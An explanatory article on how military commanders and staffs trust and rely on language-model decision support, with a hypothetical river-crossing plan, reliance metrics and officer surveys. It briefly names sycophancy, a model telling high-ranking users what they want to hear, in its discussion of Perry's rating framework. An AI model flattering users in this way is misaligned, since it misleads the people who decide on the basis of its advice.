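# Commander and staff trust in language-model decision support

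## How a military headquarters plans, and where language models have entered

Military decision support gives commanders the information and options they need to make a decision. For most of history officers did this work by hand, with maps, written estimates and briefings, and later they added software. In the last few years armed forces have also begun to use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to a request. In a headquarters, an LLM can summarise intelligence reports, draft an order or propose a plan, but officers often cannot tell at a glance whether the plan is good. Researchers who study how officers deal with this problem distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is acting on its output. Both depend a good deal on where in the headquarters the model's text is used and who has to vouch for it.

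### Commander and staff

A commander has the authority to decide and answers for the result. The staff are the officers who gather information, prepare plans and advise the commander. In a division, a formation of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, the staff has hundreds of people. They work in sections such as intelligence, operations, logistics, engineering and artillery, and a chief of staff keeps the sections on one timetable.

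Armies divide the work this way because no one person can keep track of intelligence that changes by the hour, fuel shortages, the limits that terrain puts on vehicles, and new instructions from above. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes the basic unit of staff work as the running estimate, a section's constantly updated judgment of what its part of the situation means for the mission. For example, a section would estimate that two brigades can keep moving until tomorrow night, rather than just count the fuel trucks. The commentary cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs have shown them raw data.

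Suppose a division receives an order to cross a river. An enemy brigade holds the far bank, and the division must seize enough ground there for a second division to pass through. The attack begins in 72 hours. By an old US Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below it, so the staff has 24 hours. The division could build a bridge at either of two sites, a northern one beside a town or a southern one among farmland. It has enough floating bridge for one crossing, with a little in reserve.

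### The planning process

The US Army plans with a seven-step method called the military decision-making process, and other Western armies follow much the same sequence under other names. The first step is receipt of the mission, when the staff collects maps and reports and sets a timetable, and the commander gives initial guidance on how to use the 24 hours available.

Next comes mission analysis, in which the staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The officers list the tasks that the order states and those it only implies, such as clearing mines from the near bank so that the division can cross. They separate facts from assumptions, note constraints and shortages, and study how the terrain and the enemy are likely to behave. For the river crossing, they might assume that the current will stay slow enough for a floating bridge. If rain upstream speeds up the current,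 every plan that depends on this assumption fails. The staff also drafts the mission statement and proposes criteria for comparing plans later, such as speed, expected casualties and surprise. The commander approves or changes this work, states the purpose of the operation, and indicates how much risk is acceptable and where.

In the third step the staff develops courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for accomplishing the mission. The staff usually prepares two or three that differ in substance. Crossing in the north at dawn and crossing there an hour later would count as the same COA. For each COA the officers ask whether the division can carry it out with the time and equipment it has, whether the result would justify the losses, and whether it would accomplish the mission.

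The staff then analyses each course of action by wargaming it. Officers talk through, move by move, what the division does, how the enemy responds, and what the division does about that. An intelligence officer normally plays the enemy and tries to win. Suppose the bridge is in place six hours after the attack starts and enemy artillery hits it an hour later. Somebody has to say where the reserve bridging is and how long it takes to bring up. Wargaming is slow, and a staff that is short of time tends to cut it.

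The staff then compares the courses of action (COAs) by scoring them against the criteria from mission analysis, often in a weighted table, and recommends one. The commander decides, and may accept the recommendation, change it, combine two COAs or send the staff back to work. Finally, the staff turns the decision into a written order, with annexes for each specialty, and the brigades start planning from it.

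The staff judges what is true and feasible, such as how deep the river is, whether the trucks will arrive and what the enemy will probably do. The commander judges what the mission is worth, which risk to run and which unit should run it. This division is clear in principle but less so in practice, because the commander chooses only among the courses of action that the staff has not already discarded. The criteria for comparing them also matter, since a table that gives heavy weight to speed will favour a different site from one that gives heavy weight to casualties. Software that writes any of this material can therefore affect the decision a great deal, even though the commander rightly remains the only person who decides.

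### What a language model does

Developers build an LLM by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it further so that its replies suit what people ask for. The model learns best what the writing repeats. Thousands of documents show what a military order looks like, so a model produces the right paragraphs under the right headings. But hardly any document records the depth of a river at a particular bend, and the model may still supply a plausible number in the correct unit. Researchers call false or invented content that a model presents as fact a hallucination. The invented number reads exactly like a true one because the model generates both in the same way.

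In an early article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three US Army scientists, Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, described a model as supplying an acceptable reply "without a notion of what is true or real." They added that a model may answer the same question differently at different times, which makes it hard to test. Models have improved greatly since then, and designers now connect them to documents and databases to draw on. This reduces fabrication but does not end it, because a model can still misread a document or hide a gap in one with fluent prose.

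The same three scientists recall an officer at an Army workshop on AI-generated COAs who worried about recommending a COA to his commander without being able to say why it was recommended. The model would have produced reasons if asked, but the scientists' answer was that nobody yet knew whether such an explanation was reliable, and that it might be another hallucination. With a human staff, the commander can question the officer who did the work, and that officer knows more or less where the numbers came from.

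### Where the models are now

The website GenAI.mil provides the broadest access to language models. The US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, opened it to its workforce in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok on 31 August 2026. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth telling the workforce that AI "should be your teammate." Lopez also writes that users can now get a second and a third opinion, but three models trained on much the same text probably don't provide three independent opinions.

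Use has grown quickly. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported a senior official's count of 1.7 million users among some 3 million personnel, of whom about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Early in 2025 the figure had been roughly 80,000. Training has not kept up, at least by the department's own numbers. In May its AI chief told a House subcommittee that the platform had 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had received training, or about one user in forty (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

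These counts cover everyone from payroll clerks to planners, and the department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for unclassified work, including planning and logistics. A plan for a river crossing against a real enemy would be classified. Harper also reports that the same official said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would let officers consult commercial models on such plans.

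Maven Smart System already works at that level. Palantir developed it and the government owns it. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one display. It is a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends while a person decides, and LLMs are at most one part of it. Its ancestor, Project Maven, began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone footage. Stanley reported over 50,000 users in May, and Harper reported more than 100,000 by September. European Command has built a command-and-control platform on top of Maven to replace its older shared map of the situation. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that since 1 October a new licence has opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including reserves, and that the Marines have replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application.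 Terrill also cites officials as saying that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

The department credits Maven with a large part in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran this year. Stanley testified that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets with the help of Maven and a companion data platform. Such figures measure speed and volume, but they don't show how often the system's output was wrong or how often an officer overruled it. A study of trust would need those rates.

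The project most closely tied to planning is Agent Network, which the department announced on 25 June 2026. Its agents are software that carries out a series of tasks for a user instead of answering one question at a time. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", but do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials also expect the agents to recommend courses of action, which puts the software, at least on paper, in the third step of the planning process. Testing was still to come when the project was announced, and the announcement gives little information about what a division staff can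 use now. The office that leads the project became the Super Intelligence Office in November, with its programmes unchanged.

The evidence on mission analysis is more detailed, though it comes only from a classroom. Thad Weist, who teaches tactics at the US Army Command and General Staff College, and Skyler Kepley, a major studying there, describe the trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students took about five hours to do the step in the ordinary way. Two students took two hours using LLM agents that they had set up on a Palantir platform and loaded with doctrine and the scenario. Weist and Kepley scored the machine-assisted briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, and 90 percent if they left out slides that depend on graphics. The agents could describe a map but not draw it. Weist and Kepley judged the agents' mission and problem statements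 clearer than the students'.

It was one trial with one team on each side, and Weist and Kepley mention no outside graders. "Equivalence" is also an odd measure, since a briefing could match the human version and share its mistakes. Two details deserve more attention than the time saved. The agents' briefing lacked items such as risk assessments, although a commander has to judge risk. Weist and Kepley trace these omissions to gaps in the instructions. One agent also proposed the criteria for evaluating COAs, so a model's text would have shaped the comparison two or three steps before any officer made it.

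Evidence of use in other parts of the process is uneven. The US Air Force has tried out software that generates COAs in under a minute. A Pentagon task force built an agent for officials guarding the football World Cup that cut the time needed for one type of report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The same team embeds with Army units such as the 101st Airborne Division. There is less evidence for wargaming. Stanley's testimony lists a simulation project, but it is for developing new tactics rather than helping a staff test its own plan. Officials insist that the decision stays with the commander, and suppliers have taken a similar position. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand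 Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These developments do not show that language models have already transformed staff work. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes from experience as a Pentagon staff officer that his colleagues still do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956, making charts, writing papers and carrying them from office to office. A division in the field may differ, but log-in counts are poor evidence that a model's text has reached a commander, and for most headquarters nobody has published anything better.

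### Advice at the river

In the ninth hour of the river-crossing example, the staff has one course of action of its own, a crossing in the north. An officer in the planning section asks an LLM on the classified network for another. Within a minute, the model produces two clean pages. Under its plan, the division would cross at the southern site by night, with a feint in the north to hold the enemy's attention. The bridge should be in by 0400 and the tanks over it by dawn. The pages also include a timeline, a task for each brigade, a short paragraph on risk, and a statement that the farm road on the far bank will carry tanks.

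Suppose the model's sentence about the road is wrong. No report in the division's files covers that road, and the model wrote the sentence because plans of this sort usually contain one. The division's engineer has a vague doubt, but the plan is tidy and there are fifteen hours left, so the staff briefs it and the commander approves it. By sunrise the leading tanks are stuck in a field in view of the enemy's guns. Researchers use the term automation bias for accepting bad advice from an automated system, as this headquarters did.

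Now suppose that the road is sound, that a patrol could have confirmed it, and that the southern crossing is much the better plan. The staff still rejects it, perhaps because a model got a unit's name wrong last week, or because nobody wants to defend to the commander a plan that nobody in the room wrote. The division crosses in the north, where the enemy is strongest, and loses soldiers unnecessarily. This refusal of good advice is called algorithm aversion. The model's two pages are identical in both cases, and at the ninth hour the staff has only those pages and its own knowledge of the river to go on.

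## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

A researcher at the river-crossing headquarters could measure the staff's trust in the model with a questionnaire, or their reliance on it by watching, without intervening, what they do with the two pages. The results often differ, and much confusion in the research comes from treating one as the other.

Most of the field uses the definition from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*: trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose if the agent fails. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. An engineer who has measured a river's depth herself doesn't need to trust anyone about it because she already knows the answer, and a clerk who asks a model for a synonym for "crossing" doesn't need to trust the model because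 he risks nothing.

Reliance is what the person does. Lee and See connect trust and reliance through a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. For example, an intelligence officer may believe that the model's terrain notes held up in the last exercise, feel comfortable with them, intend to use them tonight, and then paste them into the briefing. Any link can fail. Lee and See name workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the factors that intervene, and they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." Not everyone separates the terms in this way. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in a much-cited 1995 definition, made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is an intention. A few writers define trust as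 the risky act itself, which makes it the same thing as reliance, so nobody can ask whether one leads to the other.

Trustworthiness is how well a system does the job at hand, and calibration is the match between a person's trust and that performance. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use the term resolution for how finely trust follows ability. An officer who trusts a model that errs once in fifty answers as much as one that errs once in five has trust with poor resolution. People can also place trust in separate functions of one system. This matters a lot for LLMs because the same model may lay out an order perfectly but include a road that does not exist. A single figure for "trust in the model" does not show whether a person trusts it more for one function than for the other.

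Automation bias covers two kinds of error. The staff that briefed the southern crossing with its imaginary road made an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice from a machine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lee and See describe something close to an omission on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In a headquarters, the most likely omission occurs when a summary leaves out one of two hundred reports and the analyst reading it never opens the file. Omissions are hard to count because there is no accepted advice to record.

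Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is right or at least better than one's own judgment. A staff that drops the southern plan because a patrol found the road too soft has a good reason to do so, so this is not algorithm aversion.

### Where trust and reliance come apart

A major who thinks the model is unreliable may still copy its figures into his estimate because the chief of staff has ordered every section to start from the model's draft. A questionnaire would show deep distrust, even though his conduct showed complete reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) allows for this case, in which someone does not trust a system highly but has to rely on it. If the figures are wrong, his use of them meets the behavioural definition of automation bias. The order would have to change, because the major already knows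 the model's weaknesses and a course on them would not help.

Raees and Papangelis use Max Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 definition of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A captain who trusts the model and passes on whatever it produces has not shown this ability, even if he is right one night because the road happens to be sound. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, he will be too, and he will look competent. Distinguishing him from a careful officer takes a series of decisions, rather than a single one, and some of the advice in that series must be wrong.

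If an officer chooses the southern site before opening the model and the model then recommends the same site, their plans agree, but she has not followed its advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves such cases out of its measure of appropriate reliance because they give no clear sign of reliance. However, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. The officer might therefore accept a bad timeline because it comes with the site she had already chosen.

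### Counting what people do

Most behavioural measures require a person to answer alone, see the advice, and answer again, so that the researcher can compare the two answers. Researchers call the person the judge and the machine the adviser.

For numbers the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a logistics officer estimates that a crossing needs 60 trucks, the model gives 100, and the officer settles on 90. The weight of advice is (90 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60), or 0.75. A value of 0 means that he ignored the model, and 1 means that he adopted its figure. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it doesn't show whether changing the estimate was wise. The change helped if the crossing really needs 95 trucks, but if it needs 62, his first estimate was nearly right and the change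 made it worse.

For choices, researchers often use the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. This measure also doesn't distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones, as a larger example shows. An officer makes 100 yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a given road will carry tanks, first alone and then with a model's answer in front of him. Initially, he and the model are both right on 58 of them, only he is right on 12, only the model is right on 22, and both are wrong on 8. The officer alone would score 70 and the model 80. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 92.

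The officer and the model disagree on 34 judgments. The officer accepts the model's answer on 18 of the 22 where only the model is right. He keeps his own answer on 5 of the 12 where only he is right, and switches to the model's wrong answer on the other 7. His final score is 58 + 18 + 5 = 81.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that keep the good switches and the bad ones apart. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which come out like this for the officer:

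| Measure | Formula | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | switches to the model's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 25 ÷ 34 = 0.74 |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to a right model ÷ cases where the officer was wrong and the model right | 18 ÷ 22 = 0.82 |
| Relative self-reliance | own right answers kept ÷ cases where the officer was right and the model wrong | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all judgments | 81 ÷ 100 = 0.81 |

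So the officer is good at accepting the model's good advice but poor at rejecting its bad advice. The switch rate alone does not show this, because the same 25 switches could have produced very different scores. If he had accepted all 22 of the model's good answers and only 3 of its bad ones, he would have scored 89. If he had accepted all 12 bad answers and 13 good ones, he would have scored 71. Switching at random in 25 of the disagreements would have given him about 77. He scored higher than that, so he can tell good advice from bad a little.

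The final score also follows from the two ratios, as 58 + 22 × 0.82 + 12 × 0.42. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when person and machine together outperform either one alone. The officer narrowly meets that standard. He rejected 4 right answers from the model and kept 5 right answers of his own when the model was wrong, so he scores one point higher than an officer who accepts every answer without reading it.

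Studies need to report both ratios because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so participants accepted more good advice and more bad advice. A combined score can hide how people respond to wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. A headquarters that bought the system for its overall score would be no better protected against false information about a road.

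These figures are hard to obtain from a military staff for two reasons. First, relative self-reliance is calculated only from cases in which the person is right and the model wrong. The officer above had only twelve, so one more correct refusal would have raised his ratio from 0.42 to 0.50. As models improve, such cases become rarer, and researchers need longer tests to find enough of them. Second, the figures depend on the officer's own first answer, and an officer who opens the model before forming a view has none. A hurried staff is likely to work this way. An exercise can require officers to write down their own estimate first, but it then measures a more careful procedure than the one in use.

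### What questionnaires add

Trust questionnaires are easier to run and far more common. Jian and three colleagues published the best-known scale in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, some expressing confidence in the system and others suspicion, such as that the system is deceptive. Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 items and scores several things separately, including how reliable the system seems, how well the person understands it, and how inclined the person is to trust automation in general.

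A person's general propensity to trust appears to be a poor predictor of their reliance on AI assistance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no link between the two. On the premise that trust changes with experience, its own experiment has participants report their trust after each decision problem and relates those reports to their behavior on the next one.

Trust in the particular system predicts reliance better, but only to a limited extent. In a fact-checking task, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' reported trust in the AI and how often they agreed with its advice, so trust scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in agreement. Trust correlated more weakly with use of the AI's explanations (0.26), and participants with lower trust were more likely to consult the underlying evidence. One participant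 wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking in this way would also be good practice for a staff.

In the same experiment, the correlation between trust and agreement was 0.425 when the groups were pooled but negative within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups saw different kinds of explanation or none. Pooling can produce a trend that holds in none of the groups when they differ from one another in both trust and agreement. Two of the group coefficients are identical, so a reporting error is also possible. Either way, 0.425 is a shaky basis for predicting what a given officer will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation with the same coefficients but labels the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", which suggests that the terminology is still unsettled.

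Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores do not show whether people accept the right advice. They screened 729 search results and found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. High trust makes an officer accept more advice, but whether the additional advice is good, bad or both depends on the model and the officer's own knowledge. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide almost no evidence about people who do the work professionally.

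Studies with soldiers have relied on questionnaires, mostly about weapons. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 US soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events ranging from a tabletop exercise to live fire. The systems were mostly armed drones and four-legged robots. The researchers considered existing scales, including Jian's, too general for soldiers because most of the data behind them came from civilians and inexperienced young service members. They therefore wrote their own questions, some of which asked soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire.

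Mezzacappa and colleagues report that their new survey did not work very well. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike, produced four groups. One was about following the mission plan, one was about danger and negligence, and one compared the device with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, with positive statements about trust running in the opposite direction from what would be expected. The team concluded that the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, and attributed some of the trouble to questions that asked two things at once.

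The team mentions measuring reliance alongside trust only in the virtual-environment event, which involved 26 soldiers. At another event, 23 soldiers rated AI-enabled mission planning software, which is closer to staff work, but the team was still analysing the data and gives no scores. Survey experiments at West Point and the war colleges studied people closer to those who do the planning, though a soldier's confidence in an armed drone may have little in common with a planner's confidence in a paragraph of text.

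### A plan has no answer key

The ratios in the table above can be calculated only when someone knows the right answer. A patrol can find out whether the road will carry tanks. But when the commander chooses a course of action, such as the southern crossing, there is not yet a right answer, because the outcome depends on what the enemy does, the weather, and how well the brigades carry out the plan.

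The outcome of a battle does not settle whether a decision was right. If the commander chooses to fight in the south, the staff can only guess what would have happened in the north. A sound plan may also fail because a shell hits a bridge, and a reckless one may succeed because the enemy was asleep. The choice depends on values as well, since one commander would accept more casualties to gain six hours and another would not, without either being wrong about the facts.

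Staff can also accept some parts of a plan and not others, for example by keeping the model's feint, rejecting its crossing site, and rewriting its timeline. To measure reliance, a researcher would have to divide the plan into parts and decide how much weight to give each. Some parts can be checked, such as the depth of the river, the load the road will bear, and the time needed to build the bridge. Others are judgments about the enemy. Only the checkable parts can be scored, so a researcher could miss that an officer who is well calibrated on them is poorly calibrated on the judgments.

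Planting errors in a model's output is one way to measure over-reliance when a task has no single right answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people, recruited from two universities and on average 22 years old, solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had put plausible false statements into the chatbot's replies. They measured over-reliance by how far these statements appeared in, or influenced, the final work, so they did not have to judge which trip was best.

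The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling, copying and pauses. People who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the opening instructions, paste whole sections, and keep going back to its text. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked a follow-up question, and then accepted it anyway. People who caught the errors read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

An exercise director could do the same to a division staff by slipping the false sentence about the farm road into a model's draft and checking whether it reached the commander's briefing. That would test automation bias on a real planning task, but not algorithm aversion, because a staff that threw away the whole draft would pass. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and to take the work seriously or risk lower pay, which may have made them more likely to rely on the chatbot.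 An officer whose commander expects him to use the software may be in a similar position.

### Rating the adviser, or the advice

If nobody can grade the plan, one option is to assess the model instead. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), writing from inside the US Air Force, proposes judging a model much as a commander judges a junior lieutenant, by character, competence and control. Character covers ethics, fairness and safety. Competence covers truthfulness, robustness (steady performance on messy or unfamiliar input) and privacy. Control covers transparency and accountability, so that a commander can understand why the model recommended a course of action and trace the recommendation to its inputs.

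Perry breaks these into measurable items and weights each for military use. Accuracy from the model's own knowledge and resistance to false premises in a question get the highest weight, 1.5. Resistance to hallucination gets 1.4. Privacy gets 0.8, since secure networks already protect much of the data. He gives less weight to civilian safety rules because a model that refuses every question about explosives can't help a bomb-disposal team. The list is a useful corrective to commercial rankings, which don't factor in the consequences of mistakes in war.

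The framework has serious gaps as a measuring instrument, several of which Perry points out. He compared the models by judgment instead of applying the weights numerically, because the underlying scores use scales that cannot be combined. The available data did not cover control, so one of the three pillars has no scores, and he proposes two new scores that do not yet exist. His comparison, which favours OpenAI and Meta, uses 2024 benchmark data on GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period, which commercial users replaced long ago. Applying the weights would hardly have changed the order, because the largest is less than twice the smallest. Sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they want, has a weight of only 1.1, which seems low for a tool that advises high-ranking people.

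A more serious problem is that a rating describes a model's average performance, while the staff at the river must judge one plan. Perry recognizes that trust depends on context, writing that he trusts his dog not to take food off the table when he is in the room. But a high truthfulness score on general questions is weak evidence that a model is right about a farm road that no document describes. Perry ends by warning officers that models are "powerful tools—not teammates", which is hard to reconcile with the lieutenant comparison and contradicts the advice that Hegseth gave the workforce.

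Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, assess individual recommendations. They note that measures that score people on accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice need a known answer or some other independent benchmark, which often doesn't exist for the decisions where people most want help. They instead estimate how widely a recommendation holds up, which they call its warrant, by questioning the model again in four ways.

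For the river crossing, the staff might start by asking the same question ten more times to see whether the model keeps choosing the south. It would then reword the question without changing the decision, by naming the northern site first or asking which site is worse. Next it would narrow the circumstances, for example to a night after heavy rain, and finally try wider or neighbouring cases, such as a crossing by a single brigade. A recommendation that reverses under repetition or rewording has No Warrant. One that reverses only when the circumstances narrow has Conditional Warrant, one that reverses only in wider or neighbouring cases has Basic Warrant, and one that never reverses has Strong Warrant.

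Conditional Warrant is probably the most useful result for a staff. Suppose the model switches its recommendation to the north when the question includes soft ground on the far bank. The staff then knows that the plan depends on the farm road and can send a patrol to check it.

Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on seven models and 100 everyday two-way choices, such as whether a laptop or a tablet suits a college student. Stronger warrant was associated with more agreement among the 20 or so people who answered each question independently, and the link was statistically significant for six models. For 40 further questions, most of them about management and analysis, experts had decided the correct category in advance. The method matched the experts' category exactly on 30 percent of these questions with the weakest model and 60 percent with the strongest, compared with about 25 percent for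 guessing. It also exposed unstable answers that the models' stated confidence did not reveal. When asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported complete confidence and then reversed their answers under the tests.

The main objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. One that gives the same wrong answer about the road every time will pass the repetition and rewording tests, and Vardi and Sedoc accept that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. Any set of test questions is finite, and omitting one can only make the warrant look stronger than it is. If no person or machine raises the question of soft ground, the southern plan will pass. The theory also depends on "reasonable" changes of circumstance but deliberately leaves "reasonable" undefined, and staff officers would argue over which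 changes are reasonable in a war plan.

The category also depends on the model. Vardi and Sedoc asked seven models whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's total cost, and the answers fell into every category from none to strong. The method so far handles only a choice between two options, but a staff may have three courses of action and a commander who wants to merge two of them. Human agreement is also a doubtful measure for military plans, because enemy planners can anticipate the choice most people would make.

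Vardi and Sedoc do not offer the result as a rule for action, and they say that high stakes call for further scrutiny even when the warrant looks good. They also leave open whether seeing these categories helps people make better decisions. To find out, researchers would need decisions whose quality they can eventually check against an independent measure, which they lack for a river crossing.

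## Survey experiments with officers and cadets

Two of the largest experiments on this subject use aircraft identification, where researchers can know whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. The river crossing has no such correct answer. Other researchers have worked without a correct answer and asked officers how far they would trust an AI system of a given description. Their respondents include war college students, cadets and about two thousand Israeli service members. Participants in these studies judged a described weapon, a one-line identification or a proposed strike, which are quite different from the two pages that the staff at the river had to judge.

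### What the war college officers rated

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from such officers, and most of the respondents were between 36 and 55 years old. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can work out how much each one affects the rating.

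Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI system and rated their trust in each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Nine features varied:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection or relaying communications
- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
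- who regulated the system
- which other country had adopted it

Random draws produce some odd combinations. Lushenko's own example is a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

He rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reported marginal means, each of which is the average rating of all the descriptions that share one level of one feature, whatever their other features. Systems with maximum precision averaged 0.70, those with substantial precision 0.62, and those with moderate precision 0.59. On the original scale, the top and bottom figures are about 3.8 and 3.4, a difference of less than half a point. "Moderate" was the lowest level, so nobody rated a system described as inaccurate.

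Autonomy had a similar effect. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. Officers also rated manually operated systems lower. They trusted systems under American or international regulation about equally (0.66 and 0.67). Neither the platform nor the list of other adopters made a difference, even when China was on the list.

Civilian casualties affected trust most. Trust averaged 0.47 for descriptions with the highest casualties, and moving from the lowest casualty level to the highest cut trust by 0.31, nearly three times the effect of precision. One officer commented that civilian casualties were acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system without a human to hold accountable.

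The journal article calls the sample elite and representative of officers at the two colleges. In a 2024 Brookings Institution commentary on the same survey, Lushenko more modestly described a convenience sample of nearly 100 usable responses that did not represent the US military, the Army or the Navy. Each respondent gave nine ratings, for a total of more than 800 observations. He adjusted the standard errors for the repeated ratings, but no adjustment corrects for who chose to answer. The respondents do seem to have taken care, since their answers agreed 87 percent of the time when he showed them the same description before and after the nine tasks.

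In the Brookings commentary, he concludes that service members question the merits of working alongside such machines, which is more pessimistic than his results. Nearly all the averages he reports are above 0.5, the neutral point of the scale, and many are near 0.65. That looks like mild trust, with strong reservations about systems that cause many civilian deaths.

### Is this the war room?

The article's title and abstract are about strategic decision-making, the level at which leaders debate whether and how to use force, but the officers read about a large war against an equally strong enemy, in which the US Army had begun to use "a new AI-enabled military technology". The scenario then listed the circumstances in which the technology was used and the outcomes. No description mentioned a recommendation, a staff or a commander weighing options. In 2024 Lushenko had presented the same data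 as evidence about trust in machines on the battlefield and had opened with autonomous weapons.

Lushenko supports the wider claim by arguing that senior officers turn tactical operations into campaign plans, so they may judge AI by the same considerations at every level of war. He adds that senior British officers seem to use similar considerations. But the 2026 article also cites research that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. It links that research to a distinction in Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) between "autonomy in motion", such as a drone, and "autonomy at rest", which presumably includes software that advises a planner. If officers do make this distinction, their ratings of drones are a weak guide to how they would treat advice from software. Lushenko partly concedes this by suggesting that doubters rerun his survey with scenarios written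 explicitly about strategic deliberation, which nobody appears to have done.

A further difficulty would remain even with better scenarios, because trust requires uncertainty and these descriptions removed most of the uncertainty. An officer who reads that a system has maximum precision, saved 200 soldiers and caused two civilian casualties already knows how it performed, so the rating is closer to approval of a result than to confidence in an adviser. Nobody tells the staff at the river how precise the model is on farm roads, and finding that out is most of their problem.

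Two of the findings probably carry over to LLMs in rough form. Officers responded to evidence of accuracy when they had it, and they preferred shared control to both full autonomy and fully manual control. A headquarters where an LLM drafts and an officer decides has roughly this kind of shared control, at least formally.

### Cadets and British officers

A month later Lushenko gave the survey to cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities across the United States. Nearly 500 completed it. According to his commentary, they trusted AI systems more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, which appears to rest on this survey,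 examine the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. A later paper on West Point cadets summarizes Lushenko and Sparrow's results as showing that cadets trust AI in principle but hold a conservative view of how armies should use and supervise it.

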